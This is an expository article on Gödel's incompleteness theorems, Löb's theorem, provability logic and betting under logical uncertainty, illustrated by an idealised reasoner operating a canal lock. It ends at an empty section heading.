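# Bets, self-reference and the limits of justification for a reasoner unsure of its own consistency

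## What it means for a reasoner to prove, believe and bet

Logicians often study reasoning through an idealised believer, a *reasoner*, which believes a statement exactly when it can prove that statement from fixed axioms. Suppose such a reasoner runs a canal lock. It opens the upper gate only after it has proved, from axioms about arithmetic and the lock, that the lower gate is shut. It then considers whether it should rely on its own proofs to open gates. This rule is good only if the statements the reasoner proves are true. At the very least, the reasoner must never prove a contradiction, because every statement follows from a contradiction, including the statement that an open gate is shut.

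Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent reasoner with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. If it keeps acting on its proofs, it relies on something it has not proved, and some authors call this a bet. What "prove", "believe" and "bet" mean determines whether it is one, and whether the situation also explains things such as curiosity or the endless pursuit of goals.

### Theories, proofs and beliefs

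A formal theory T has a formal language, axioms and rules of inference. Peter Smith's textbook *An Introduction to Gödel's Theorems* also requires that a mechanical procedure can decide whether a string of symbols is a sentence, whether a sentence is an axiom, and whether an array of sentences is a correct proof. All the later results depend on this requirement. Proofs can have any finite length. A sentence A is a theorem of T, written T ⊢ A, if it has a proof from the axioms of T. The standard example of a formal theory is Peano arithmetic, or PA, which has axioms for zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, plus an induction principle by which whatever holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, holds of every number.

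The reasoner believes exactly the theorems of its theory. This is an idealisation that gives the reasoner unlimited time and memory, so it believes whatever follows from its axioms, however long the proof. Smith idealises computation in a similar way, counting a function as computable even if existing machines would need longer than the universe has left. He defends this by saying that he wants to prove limits, and a limit that holds with unlimited resources also holds with fewer. Positive claims about the reasoner transfer less easily to people. Someone who accepts the axioms of PA does not thereby believe every theorem of PA, and most people believe many things they could not prove from any axioms.

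Even with unlimited time, the reasoner cannot always find out whether a given sentence is among its beliefs. A machine can generate all possible proofs in order and list their conclusions, so every theorem eventually appears. But for most interesting theories, no mechanical method can determine in advance whether a given sentence will appear.

### Consistent but wrong

A theory is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, gives three ways of spelling this out:

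- T never proves both a sentence A and its negation ¬A.
- T does not prove ⊥, where ⊥ is some fixed absurdity such as 0 = 1.
- There is at least one sentence that T does not prove.

In classical logic these come to the same thing, since a theory with one contradiction proves every sentence there is.

Soundness is a stronger condition than consistency. A theory is sound if all its theorems are true on the intended reading of its language. Every sound theory is consistent, because contradictions are not true, but many consistent theories are unsound. Smith gives a toy example whose language has three sentence letters, p, q and r, with the usual "and", "or", "not" and "if", and whose only axiom is ¬p. Let p mean "the lower gate is open". The theory is consistent because, if p is assigned false, the axiom is true and so is everything that follows from it by valid rules, so no contradiction can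 follow. But if the gate is in fact open, the axiom is false and the theory is unsound. With q and ¬r as further axioms, the theory proves or refutes every sentence in its language. The reasoner then has an opinion on every question it can ask and never contradicts itself, but it is still wrong about the gate.

### How arithmetic can describe proofs

For the reasoner to consider its own proofs, its language must be able to describe them, but the language of arithmetic can describe only numbers. Gödel solved this by assigning a number to each symbol. If "0" is assigned 1 and "=" is assigned 2, the sentence "0 = 0" becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Since a number breaks down into primes in only one way, 90 can be decoded as "0 = 0". The same method turns a proof, which is a sequence of sentences, into one (enormous) number. Many codes would work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's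 *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, the important requirement is that expressions can be converted to numbers and back mechanically.

Checking a proof is mechanical too, so it becomes a calculation with code numbers. There is an arithmetical formula Prf(x, y) that holds when x is the code of a proof of the sentence with code y. For any two particular numbers, T can work out whether the formula holds. "The sentence with code y is provable" then becomes "there is a number x such that Prf(x, y)". The usual abbreviation is □A, which one can read as the reasoner's own statement "I can prove A". (The notation misleads slightly, because only the code number of A occurs in □A, and not A itself.)

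Consistency is now also a statement of arithmetic, ¬□⊥, which means "I cannot prove the absurdity". It is written Con(T) when the theory needs to be named. Logicians also write it ◇⊤, where ⊤ is a fixed triviality such as 0 = 0 and ◇A is short for ¬□¬A, "I cannot refute A".

A consistent theory can still prove something false. Solovay (2004), in *PA is consistent*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, gives the example of PA with the added axiom ¬Con(PA). If PA is consistent, then by Gödel's result it does not prove Con(PA), so adding the negation creates no contradiction. The enlarged theory is therefore consistent, but it proves the falsehood that PA is inconsistent. For readers who doubt PA itself, Solovay offers the same example with Robinson arithmetic, a much weaker theory without induction, where even a very cautious background theory is enough for the argument.

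*The consistency of inconsistency claims* (Oxford University Press, 2016) extends the example. Call the enlarged theory T₂. T₂ contains everything in PA, so a contradiction in PA would also be a contradiction in T₂, and T₂ can prove this. Since T₂ also proves ¬Con(PA), it proves ¬Con(T₂). A reasoner with this theory is consistent but believes that it isn't. Adding the true axiom Con(T₂) would make it inconsistent, while adding the false axiom ¬Con(T₂) would leave it consistent.

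### Self-reference and the derivability conditions

Talk about proofs in general is not yet talk about oneself. The missing piece is the diagonal lemma. For any formula A(x) with one open place, there is a sentence D such that

T ⊢ D ↔ A(⌜D⌝),

where ⌜D⌝ is the numeral for D's code. In words, T proves that D is true if and only if D's own code number has the property A.

The proof is short, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* gives it in full. Every formula with an open place has a code number, which can be written into the formula's own open place. Call the resulting sentence the self-application of the formula. Producing it is mechanical, so arithmetic can describe the operation. Let B(x) be the formula "the self-application of formula number x has property A", and let k be B's code number. Write k into B's open place and call the result D. Then D amounts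 to "the self-application of formula number k has property A". Since formula number k is B, and the self-application of B is D, D amounts to "D has property A".

The lemma shows only that T proves the two sides of the equivalence to have the same truth value, not that they have the same meaning. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against taking too seriously the idea that D "says of itself" that it has the property A. The equivalence is enough for Gödel's theorem, where he applied the construction to "x is not provable".

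Arguments about □ also need some facts about how provability behaves. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays set out a version in 1939, and Martin Löb simplified it in 1955 into what are now the three derivability conditions:

- P1: if T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ □A. Whatever the reasoner proves, it can prove that it proves. It takes the code number of the proof and checks the calculation.
- P2: T ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). The reasoner knows that it can combine proofs. Put a proof of A → B after a proof of A, add B as the last line, and the result is a proof of B.
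- P3: T ⊢ □A → □□A. The reasoner knows that P1 holds of it: if it can prove A, it can prove that it can. This is the laborious one, and *The Unprovability of Consistency* puts the full argument for PA at about a dozen pages.

The list does not include the *reflection principle* □A → A, "if I can prove A, then A is true", which the reasoner at the lock wanted. Even the single instance for ⊥, □⊥ → ⊥, is equivalent to the reasoner's consistency. P1 applies only to sentences the reasoner has proved, so it does not amount to A → □A, which would mean that every truth is provable.

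The conditions also do not define provability. The formula "x is the code of a sentence", which *The Unprovability of Consistency* gives as an exercise, satisfies all three but has nothing to do with proof.

### One discovery against an endless search

In arithmetic, the consistency of T is written as Con(T), the claim that no number codes a proof of ⊥ in T. The claim covers every number, and a finite calculation can check whether any given number codes such a proof.

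If the claim is false, some number refutes it. A reasoner that works through all proofs in order will eventually reach that number, and a mechanical check will confirm the contradiction. If the claim is true, the search never ends, and even a billion proofs without a contradiction don't rule one out in the next. Aaronson's *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* describes a machine that halts if and only if ZF, a standard axiom system for set theory, contains a contradiction. Anyone who saw it halt would know that ZF is inconsistent, but no amount of watching it run would show that ZF is consistent.

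Some theories can still be known to be consistent. The truth-value argument established the toy theory's consistency in a few lines, without searching through any proofs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many theories within the scope of Gödel's theorem can be conclusively proved consistent, though not inside the theory itself. A proof inside the theory would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency.

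The same asymmetry limits which false statements a consistent theory can prove. Suppose T proves that every number has a certain checkable property, but the number n lacks it. If T has enough arithmetic to do the calculation for n, it also proves that n lacks the property, and so contradicts itself. Such a theory, if consistent, therefore proves no false statement of this form, and Raatikainen (2011) points out in *Inconsistency of P* that the converse also holds for such theories. But a consistent theory can prove a false statement that some number has a checkable property. For example, PA with the axiom ¬Con(PA) can be consistent and still prove that some proof in PA ends in a contradiction, though it never produces such a proof.

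### Assuming a statement and pricing it

Suppose the reasoner at the lock can prove "if the sensor works, the lower gate is shut", but can't prove that the sensor works. It can bet on the sensor in two ways, which lead to different behaviour. One is to take "the sensor works" as an axiom. The reasoner then believes everything that follows and opens the upper gate, whether a mistake would wet the towpath or drown the crew. The other is to give the statement a *betting price*, the amount between 0 and 1 that an agent regards as fair, whether buying or selling, for a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. Say the price is 0.98, opening the gate gains 1 if the sensor works, and a flood loses 100. The expected result of opening the gate is 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.02, so the reasoner keeps it shut. The price lets it take into account how bad a mistake would be, which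 it can't do once it has assumed that the sensor works.

Betting prices have to fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the reason to Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing, and to Bruno de Finetti. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that guarantees one side a net loss. Suppose an agent sets these prices on a theory:

- 0.10 for "its shortest proof of a contradiction has fewer than a million symbols";
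- 0.20 for "its shortest proof of a contradiction has a million symbols or more";
- 0.25 for "it is inconsistent".

A bookmaker sells the agent the tickets on length for a total of 0.30 and buys the ticket on inconsistency from the agent for 0.25, so the agent is down 0.05 before any ticket is settled.

| Shortest proof of a contradiction | Agent receives | Agent pays out | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
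| Under a million symbols | 1 | 1 | −0.05 |
| A million symbols or more | 1 | 1 | −0.05 |
| None exists | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |

If the price for inconsistency had been above 0.30, the bookmaker would have traded in the other direction. The general theorem is that an agent is open to such a book if its prices break any of the basic rules of probability: no price is negative, a tautology has price 1, and the price of "A or B" is the sum of the prices of A and B when A and B cannot both be true. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that, conversely, prices that obey the rules allow no such book, given suitable limits on the bets.

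This is a weak warning about money, because the agent can decline to bet, and a careless bookmaker could take the wrong side of the trades and hand it a sure gain. Alan Hájek turned that possibility into a parallel "Czech Book" argument for breaking the rules. Ramsey and de Finetti both saw the fault as a kind of inconsistency, which seems the better reading, because the tickets on length together pay exactly what the ticket on inconsistency pays, and the agent has put two prices on the same payoff.

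Logical and mathematical statements are harder to price. Some versions of the rules require a price of 1 only for tautologies, others for every logical truth or even every necessary truth. An ordinary agent can hardly follow the stricter versions, since it may not know that a complicated formula is a logical truth, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that middling confidence can then be more reasonable than certainty. The idealised reasoner doesn't have this problem, because it already believes every logical truth. It still has to price the statements its theory neither proves nor refutes, which may include its own consistency. That statement is true or false as a matter of arithmetic, and on the usual view arithmetical truths are necessary, so the strictest rule permits only a price of 0 or 1 for it, while the weaker rules allow 0.9.

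A sure loss also requires someone to settle the bets. A ticket on inconsistency pays when someone finds a contradiction. If the theory is consistent, a ticket on consistency never comes due, because the search for a contradiction never ends. Anyone studying betting under logical uncertainty therefore has to explain what a fair price for such a ticket could mean.

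## 1931 to 1961: what a reasoner can prove about its own limits

Gödel (1931), in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica And Related Systems*, showed that a consistent reasoner with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. If it could, it would not need to assume its consistency or bet on it. His example was a system he called P, which combines axioms for the whole numbers with the logic of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. He used only two facts about P, that its axioms and rules are mechanical and that it can carry out mechanical calculations. The result therefore also applies to set theory, and it still applies when further axioms are added, as long as a machine can recognise them and the enlarged system is consistent.

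### A sentence equivalent to its own unprovability

Applied to the formula "x is not provable", the diagonal lemma gives a sentence G with

T ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G.

Suppose T proves G. Then T proves □G, by P1, and also ¬□G, which follows from G and the equivalence, so T is inconsistent. A consistent T therefore does not prove G. The equivalence is a truth of elementary arithmetic, so if T is consistent, G is true.

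Showing that T can't refute G takes more than consistency. Suppose T proves ¬G. Then it proves □G, which means "some number codes a proof of G". If T is consistent, no number does, and T proves this of each of 0, 1, 2 and so on. So T proves that there is a number of a certain kind, and also proves of each particular number that it is not of that kind. This isn't a contradiction, because a proof is finite and can't combine infinitely many results. Gödel ruled the case out with a stronger assumption, ω-consistency, which forbids exactly this combination. Every sound theory is ω-consistent, but not every consistent theory is. Gödel pointed out that if P is consistent, then adding ¬G to it as an axiom gives a theory that is consistent but not ω-consistent.

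J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936 by using a different sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the first incompleteness theorem in his improved form: any consistent formal system T with a certain amount of arithmetic leaves some sentence neither proved nor refuted. Rosser's sentence R is equivalent to "for every proof of R, there is a proof of ¬R with a smaller code number". Suppose a consistent T proved R, and the proof had code number n. T could then also prove that no number below n codes a proof of ¬R, which would refute R. Suppose instead that T proved ¬R, and the proof had code number m. T could then prove that no number up to m codes a proof of R. Any proof of R would therefore have a code number above m, and the proof of ¬R would have a smaller one, so T would prove R. Either way, T would be inconsistent.

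### The second theorem

The argument that a consistent T does not prove G is short and concerns only proofs, so T can carry it out itself. Reason inside T and suppose □G. Then □□G, by P3. T proves G → ¬□G, so by P1 and P2, □G also gives □¬□G. The reasoner can therefore prove □G and can prove ¬□G, and by putting the two proofs together it can prove ⊥. This establishes T ⊢ □G → □⊥. Turned round, it reads

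T ⊢ Con → ¬□G,

and since T treats ¬□G and G as equivalent,

T ⊢ Con → G.

The second incompleteness theorem follows. If T proved Con, it would prove G and therefore be inconsistent. So a consistent T does not prove Con.

T also proves G → Con. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including G, and T can prove this, which gives □⊥ → □G and hence ¬□G → ¬□⊥. G is therefore equivalent in T to Con, the statement the reasoner at the lock most wanted to prove.

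Gödel only sketched the proof of the second theorem and never published the sequel in which he promised to give the details. The theorem threatened Hilbert's plan to secure strong theories such as set theory by proving their consistency in a much weaker theory about finite strings of symbols. As *The Unprovability of Consistency* explains, if set theory cannot prove its own consistency, no weaker theory can prove it either, because set theory can prove whatever the weaker theory can. Gödel allowed that Hilbert's plan could still work, since there might be finite methods of proof that P could not express. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of arithmetic using a form of induction that runs past all the finite numbers. Arithmetic does not provide this induction, so someone who doubts arithmetic has to trust Gentzen's induction instead.

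### Löb's theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about a sentence of the opposite kind, an H with T ⊢ H ↔ □H. Is H provable? Both answers look coherent: if H is provable it is true, and if it isn't provable it is false. Georg Kreisel discussed the problem the next year but left it open. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, proved that H is provable. His first version dealt only with Henkin's sentence, and a referee suggested the general statement now known as Löb's theorem:

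if T ⊢ □A → A, then T ⊢ A.

The proof follows the pattern of a paradox in ordinary language that Löb describes in the same paper. Let B be the sentence "if this sentence is true, then so is A", where A is any sentence. Suppose B is true. Then, by what B states, A is true. So if B is true, A is true, which is what B states. B is therefore true, and so is A. Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable". The paradox needs the step from "B is true" to B, which is harmless for truth. The step from □A to A cannot be taken for granted, so the theorem assumes it.

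Assume, then, that T ⊢ □A → A, and use the diagonal lemma to find a sentence S equivalent to □S → A. The steps, as *The Unprovability of Consistency* sets them out, are these:

1. T ⊢ S ↔ (□S → A), by the diagonal lemma.
2. T ⊢ S → (□S → A), one half of step 1.
3. T ⊢ □(S → (□S → A)), from step 2 by P1.
4. T ⊢ □S → □(□S → A), from step 3 by P2.
5. T ⊢ □S → (□□S → □A), from step 4 by P2.
6. T ⊢ □S → □□S, by P3.
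7. T ⊢ □S → □A, from steps 5 and 6.
8. T ⊢ □A → A, the assumption.
9. T ⊢ □S → A, from steps 7 and 8.
10. T ⊢ S, from steps 1 and 9.
11. T ⊢ □S, from step 10 by P1.
12. T ⊢ A, from steps 9 and 11.

The assumption enters only at step 8. Steps 1 to 7 hold for any A and generalize the argument of the previous section. If A is ⊥, then S is equivalent to □S → ⊥, which is ¬□S. S is then a Gödel sentence G, and step 7 becomes □G → □⊥.

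The second theorem follows from Löb's theorem when A is ⊥. Since □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to Con, a proof of Con in T would give T ⊢ ⊥, and T would be inconsistent.

Löb's theorem can also be derived from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which may make it less surprising. Suppose T proves □A → A, and add ¬A to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves ¬□A, "T does not prove A". If T does not prove A, then adding ¬A to T creates no contradiction. This reasoning can be formalized in the enlarged theory, which therefore proves its own consistency. By the second theorem, the enlarged theory is inconsistent, so T proves A.

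Let A be "the lower gate is shut". The reasoner at the lock would like to prove in advance the reflection principle "if I can prove A, then A is true", so that it can safely adopt the rule "open the upper gate after a proof of A". By Löb's theorem, it can prove this principle only if it can already prove A. In that case the principle adds nothing, since it follows trivially from A.

The restriction applies to sound reasoners too. If T is sound and proves □A, then □A is true, so T proves A. Someone outside T can therefore rely on the step from "T proves that it proves A" to "T proves A". But this is a fact about what T proves, and it does not let T prove □A → A for every A.

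### What the reasoner knows about its limits

Together, the results above give

T ⊢ Con → (G ∧ ¬□G).

The reasoner can prove "if I am consistent, there is a truth I cannot prove", with G as the example. It can also prove the second incompleteness theorem about itself. Since T proves Con → G, a proof of Con would give a proof of G, which would give a proof of ⊥ because □G → □⊥. Each step of this argument can be proved in T, so T proves Con → ¬□Con, "if I am consistent, I cannot prove that I am".

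The "if" is necessary because a consistent reasoner cannot prove that there are truths it can't prove, or even that there is some sentence, true or false, that it can't prove. The weaker claim is equivalent to Con, the statement that the reasoner is consistent, and T can prove the equivalence. Gödel defined consistency this way in a footnote, as the existence of an unprovable formula.

The same holds for each individual sentence. For any A, T ⊢ ¬□A → Con, so a consistent T never proves ¬□A. If the reasoner has proved that the lower gate is shut, it still can't prove that it will never prove the gate open. It can prove only that it would be inconsistent if it did.

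The reasoner could take Con as a new axiom, which is a bet of the first kind described earlier. This gives a different reasoner, with the theory T + Con(T), that can prove that T is consistent and that there is a truth T can't prove. But if the new theory is consistent, the new reasoner can't prove that it is, and the same limit applies however often the step is repeated.

Three theories built on Peano arithmetic (PA) show how much a reasoner's conclusions about itself can differ from the truth. The table assumes that PA is sound.

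| Theory | What it proves about PA | What it proves about itself | The facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA | Neither that PA is consistent nor that it isn't | The same | Consistent |
| PA + Con(PA) | PA is consistent, and there is a truth PA cannot prove | Neither that it is consistent nor that it isn't | Consistent |
| PA + ¬Con(PA) | PA is inconsistent | It is inconsistent | Consistent |

PA does not prove ¬Con(PA), because a sound theory proves no falsehoods. PA + Con(PA) only adds a true axiom, so it is also sound. It too neither proves nor refutes its own consistency.

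The third theory is Solovay's example of a consistent theory with a false theorem. Since it proves its own inconsistency, it also proves □A for every sentence A, so a reasoner with this theory believes that it can prove anything, including 0 = 1. The theory also refutes □⊥ → ⊥, because it proves □⊥ and refutes ⊥. A cautious reasoner merely fails to prove this instance of the reflection principle, but this one believes that it is false, and therefore that its own proofs sometimes lead to falsehoods. The only false assumption it needs is ¬Con(PA). Gödel mentioned the possibility of such theories in a brief parenthesis in 1931.

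If we assume only that PA is consistent, and not that it is sound, the third theory is safer than the second. Consistency alone is enough for Solovay's example, but it does not rule out that PA proves ¬Con(PA), in which case adding Con(PA) would create a contradiction.

Among theories to which the second theorem applies, only an inconsistent one proves its own consistency. An outsider who sees such a reasoner prove its own consistency therefore knows that it is inconsistent. Seeing it prove its own inconsistency doesn't settle the question, because an inconsistent theory proves both its consistency and its inconsistency, while the third theory is consistent and proves only its inconsistency.

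### Gödel's disjunction

In 1951 Gödel gave a lecture to the American Mathematical Society on what his theorems imply about the human mind. He distinguished objective mathematics, which contains all mathematical truths, from subjective mathematics, which contains everything that humans can prove. "Prove" has a wider sense here than before, because a human proof may use any axiom that humans can see to be true and need not stay within one formal system.

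*On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) reconstructs the lecture's argument. Let K be the set of statements an idealised human mind can prove, and assume that all of them are true. Let F be a formal system, or equivalently a machine that lists the system's theorems. If humans can prove that everything in F is true, they can also prove that F is consistent. F cannot prove this, so F does not contain all of K. But some F might still produce exactly K if humans cannot prove that F is sound. Gödel accepted this possibility. He said that people could then know the machine's soundness at most with "empirical certainty", by checking many of its outputs, in passages quoted in *Gödel and the fundamental incompleteness of human self-knowledge* (Fano and Graziani, 2011). Such a mind would be a machine that could not fully understand its own workings, and it would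 mistake this inability for inexhaustibility.

Gödel therefore claimed only a disjunction. Either no machine produces exactly K, or there are arithmetical truths that no human could ever prove. Suppose a machine F does produce exactly K. Then F produces only truths, so it is consistent, and Con(F) is a truth that F does not produce. Since F produces everything humans can prove, no human can prove Con(F). Nor can a human prove its negation, which is false. Gödel stated these unprovable truths as Diophantine problems, which concern whether equations with whole-number coefficients have whole-number solutions. Both halves of the disjunction may hold, so even if no machine produces exactly K, there might still be problems that no human could ever solve. Gödel believed that only the first half holds, but he did not think he had proved this.

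Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact". Koellner largely supports him, reporting that William Reinhardt derived it in a formal system with axioms for arithmetic, truth and what the idealised mind can prove. But one of those axioms is that whatever the mind can prove is true, so the derivation applies only to an idealised mind that never proves anything false. Actual mathematicians make mistakes. Gottlob Frege, for instance, published a system for arithmetic in which Russell found a contradiction.

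The idealisation is also hard to define. Fano and Graziani observe that even a large community of mathematicians proves only finitely many theorems, and that a finite list of theorems does not determine which program produced it. Asking which machine a mathematician is equivalent to makes sense only if a standard of correct proof determines what mathematicians would prove with unlimited time. Fano and Graziani accept such a standard, a view they call "minimal Platonism".

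### Lucas and Penrose

The philosopher J. R. Lucas defended one half of the disjunction outright in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961). Suppose someone claims that a certain machine can prove everything a human mathematician can. The machine corresponds to a formal system F, which has its own Gödel sentence G. If F is consistent, the machine cannot prove G, but a human who follows Gödel's reasoning sees that G is true. The human can therefore do something the machine can't, and the same argument works against any other machine. Ernest Nagel and James Newman had argued along similar lines in 1956, and the physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989).

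The argument goes wrong in claiming that the human sees that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* F is consistent, then G is true. The machine can prove this too, as the statement Con → G, from which the second theorem follows. The human gets further than the machine only by knowing that F is consistent, and Gödel's theorem does not provide that knowledge.

Koellner gives an example that shows how much Lucas's argument requires. Let F be PA with the Riemann Hypothesis as an extra axiom. The hypothesis is a famous unsolved problem about the distribution of prime numbers, and Kreisel showed that it can be stated as a claim that every number has a certain checkable property. If the claim is false, F is inconsistent, because PA can verify a counterexample. If it is true, all the axioms of F are true, so F is consistent. Anyone who can see whether F is consistent can therefore settle the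 Riemann Hypothesis.

Lucas could reply that he is talking about an idealised mind, which may be able to settle the Riemann Hypothesis even if nobody has done so yet. But his argument has to apply to every machine, so the idealised mind would have to recognise, for every formal system, whether it is consistent. No machine can do that. Anyone who grants the mind this ability has assumed that it isn't a machine, and Gödel's theorem then adds nothing to the argument. Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound" algorithm. That conclusion is compatible with their using a sound algorithm that they can't know to be sound, which is the possibility Gödel left open. In 1994 Penrose proposed a second argument, which Koellner considers separately because it needs a notion of truth that applies to statements about truth.

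In the comments under the blog post *Incompleteness ex machina*, Aaronson (2018) makes the same point about actual mathematicians, who are not absolutely certain that their unproved formal systems are consistent, any more than machines would be. They have a degree of confidence, which can be very high and still change. In the same discussion, he put his confidence that e + π is irrational, which nobody has proved, at 99.99999%, then lowered it to 99.99% after a commenter questioned the figure. A machine could presumably hold and revise such a degree of confidence too, so the human has no obvious advantage here.

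### Knowing one's code or one's truthfulness

The failure of Lucas's argument leaves open what a machine could know about being a machine. Reinhardt studied this in the 1980s by adding to the language of arithmetic a symbol K, where Kφ means "I know φ". The axioms for K are generous:

- K holds of every logical truth.
- If K(φ → ψ) and Kφ, then Kψ.
- If Kφ, then φ is true. Call this truthfulness.
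- If Kφ, then KKφ.

The machine also knows the axioms of PA and these axioms about K, including its own truthfulness. Koellner points out that this is already a great idealisation, because most logical truths have more symbols than there are fundamental particles in the observable universe.

Reinhardt considered three claims. The first is that there is a program that lists exactly what the machine knows. The second is that the machine knows there is such a program. The third is that there is a particular program that the machine knows to be its own. Reinhardt proved that the first is compatible with the axioms and that the third contradicts them. He conjectured that the second is compatible too, and Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000. So the machine can know that it is a machine without being able to know which one. Koellner concludes that nobody can derive Lucas's conclusion from these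 axioms, which seem to include everything Lucas and Penrose assumed in their first arguments.

Löb's theorem explains why the third claim fails. If the machine knows that program e lists exactly what it knows, it can replace "I know φ" with the arithmetical statement "program e lists φ", written □φ. This □ satisfies the three derivability conditions that Löb's theorem requires. The machine knows that it is truthful, so it knows □⊥ → ⊥. By Löb's theorem it then knows ⊥, which is impossible for a truthful machine. Carlson's machine avoids this because it cannot identify K with any particular arithmetical formula. The diagonal lemma works on formulas about code numbers, and K is not one.

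Another way to avoid the contradiction is to give up the machine's knowledge that it is truthful. In *A machine that knows its own code*, Alexander (2018) constructs a truthful machine that knows exactly which program it is but does not know that it is truthful. Alexander first presented the result in a 2013 dissertation.

For each number n, there is a theory that contains the axioms of arithmetic, the axioms for K other than truthfulness, and the further axiom "program n lists exactly what I know". The theory also states that the machine knows each of these axioms. A mechanical procedure turns n into a program f(n) that lists everything that follows from this theory. For most choices of n, program n lists something else, and the further axiom is false. But Kleene's recursion theorem, which does for programs roughly what the diagonal lemma does for sentences, guarantees some n for which programs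 n and f(n) list the same things. With that n, the further axiom is true of a machine that knows exactly what follows from the theory. Alexander then checks that the other axioms are also true of this machine. This proves from the outside that everything the machine knows is true, which the machine cannot prove itself.

So a truthful machine of this kind can know that it is truthful and that it has some program, or it can know exactly which program it has, but not both. The reasoner at the lock can write out its own provability formula □ in full, which amounts to knowing its own code, but it cannot prove that what it proves is true.

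The restriction concerns a machine's knowledge of itself. Alexander also reports results about groups of machines. Each machine in the group knows the exact program of every member, including itself, and knows that the machines below it in a certain ordering are truthful. Such groups exist if the ordering has no infinite descending chain, which would be an endless sequence of machines in which each knows that the next is truthful. If the ordering has such a chain, no such group exists, provided the machines also know some basic facts about computable orderings.

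## 1976 to 1987: the logics of self-reference and Smullyan's reasoners

The theorems of Gödel and Löb are general laws about □. For example, any reasoner with enough arithmetic can prove Con → ¬□Con, whatever else its theory contains. In 1976 Robert Solovay found all such laws. He gave one logic for the laws about its own provability that a sound reasoner can prove, and a larger logic for those that are true. The larger logic adds truths that the reasoner can't prove about itself, such as its own consistency. A machine can decide whether any given formula is one of these unprovable truths.

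### GL and its diagrams

The smaller logic is GL, named after Gödel and Löb. Its formulas contain sentence letters p, q and so on, the absurdity ⊥, the usual connectives and □. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives it these axioms:

- all tautologies;
- □(A → B) → (□A → □B), which is the derivability condition P2;
- □(□A → A) → □A, which is Löb's theorem stated in the reasoner's own language.

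The rules are modus ponens (from A and A → B, infer B) and necessitation (from A, infer □A), which corresponds to P1.

P3, □A → □□A, isn't on the list because it follows from the rest. Let C be A ∧ □A. If A and □C are true, then □A is true because C implies A, so C is true. GL therefore proves A → (□C → C). Necessitation and P2 then give □A → □(□C → C), and Löb's axiom gives □A → □C. Since C also implies □A, □C implies □□A.

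Logicians use diagrams to find out what GL doesn't prove. A diagram has finitely many points, called worlds, and arrows between them. If arrows lead from u to v and from v to w, there is also an arrow from u to w, and no path of arrows leads back to its start. Each letter is true or false at each world, and the connectives work as usual. □A is true at a world if A is true at every world that its arrows reach. Krister Segerberg proved in 1971 that GL proves exactly the formulas that are true at every world of every such diagram.

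Because a diagram is finite and has no loops, every path ends at a dead end, a world with no outgoing arrows. At a dead end, □A is true for every A, even ⊥, because the dead end reaches no world where A could fail. If we read the diagram as describing the reasoner, a dead end is a case in which the reasoner proves everything.

Löb's axiom depends on the absence of loops. Suppose □A is false at a world w. Then w reaches a world where A is false. From there, keep moving along arrows to further worlds where A is false until there are no more. At the last such world A is false but □A is true, so □A → A is false. Since w reaches that world, □(□A → A) is false at w. So whenever □(□A → A) is true at w, □A is true too. Now suppose there is a single world with an arrow to itself, and A is false there. Then □A is false, so □A → A is true, and so is □(□A → A), which makes Löb's axiom false at that world.

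A machine can decide whether a formula is provable in GL, though not in PA, by searching the diagrams up to a size that depends on the formula.

### Solovay's two theorems

An instance of a formula of GL is a sentence of arithmetic made by replacing each letter with a sentence of arithmetic and reading □ as provability in PA. Solovay's first theorem is that GL proves a formula if and only if PA proves all its instances. His second theorem is that a logic called GLS proves a formula if and only if all its instances are true, as Kushida (2019) summarises it in *A Proof Theory for the Logic of Provability in True Arithmetic*.

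Half of the first theorem is easy. PA satisfies the derivability conditions and can prove Löb's theorem about itself, so it proves every instance of every formula that GL proves. For the other half, Solovay took a formula that GL doesn't prove and a diagram in which it fails. He then used self-reference to construct sentences of arithmetic that imitate the diagram, which gave him an instance of the formula that PA doesn't prove.

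The first theorem also holds for many other theories. Dick de Jongh and colleagues pointed out in 1991 that a theory needs only a modest amount of arithmetic and must not prove any false sentence of the form "some number has this checkable property". Every sound theory meets the second requirement. PA + ¬Con(PA) doesn't, and it proves □⊥, which GL doesn't prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the theorem's generality as a weakness too, since GL can't distinguish one such theory from another. A reasoner with PA and a reasoner with a much stronger sound theory prove the same laws about their own provability.

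GLS has a simple definition, which Kashima and Kato (2023), in *Semantical cut-elimination for the provability logic of true arithmetic*, give in a single sentence. Its axioms are all the theorems of GL and all formulas □A → A, and its only rule is modus ponens. The reflection principles □A → A belong in GLS because everything a sound reasoner proves is true. But GLS has to drop necessitation, because keeping it would lead to a contradiction:

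1. □⊥ → ⊥, a reflection principle.
2. □(□⊥ → ⊥), from step 1 by necessitation.
3. □⊥, from step 2 by Löb's axiom.
4. ⊥, from steps 1 and 3.

Step 1 means that the reasoner is consistent, which is true. Step 2 means that the reasoner can prove this, which is false by Gödel's second theorem. Necessitation is safe in GL because the reasoner can prove every line of a GL proof, but the lines of a GLS proof only have to be true.

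### The truths between GL and GLS

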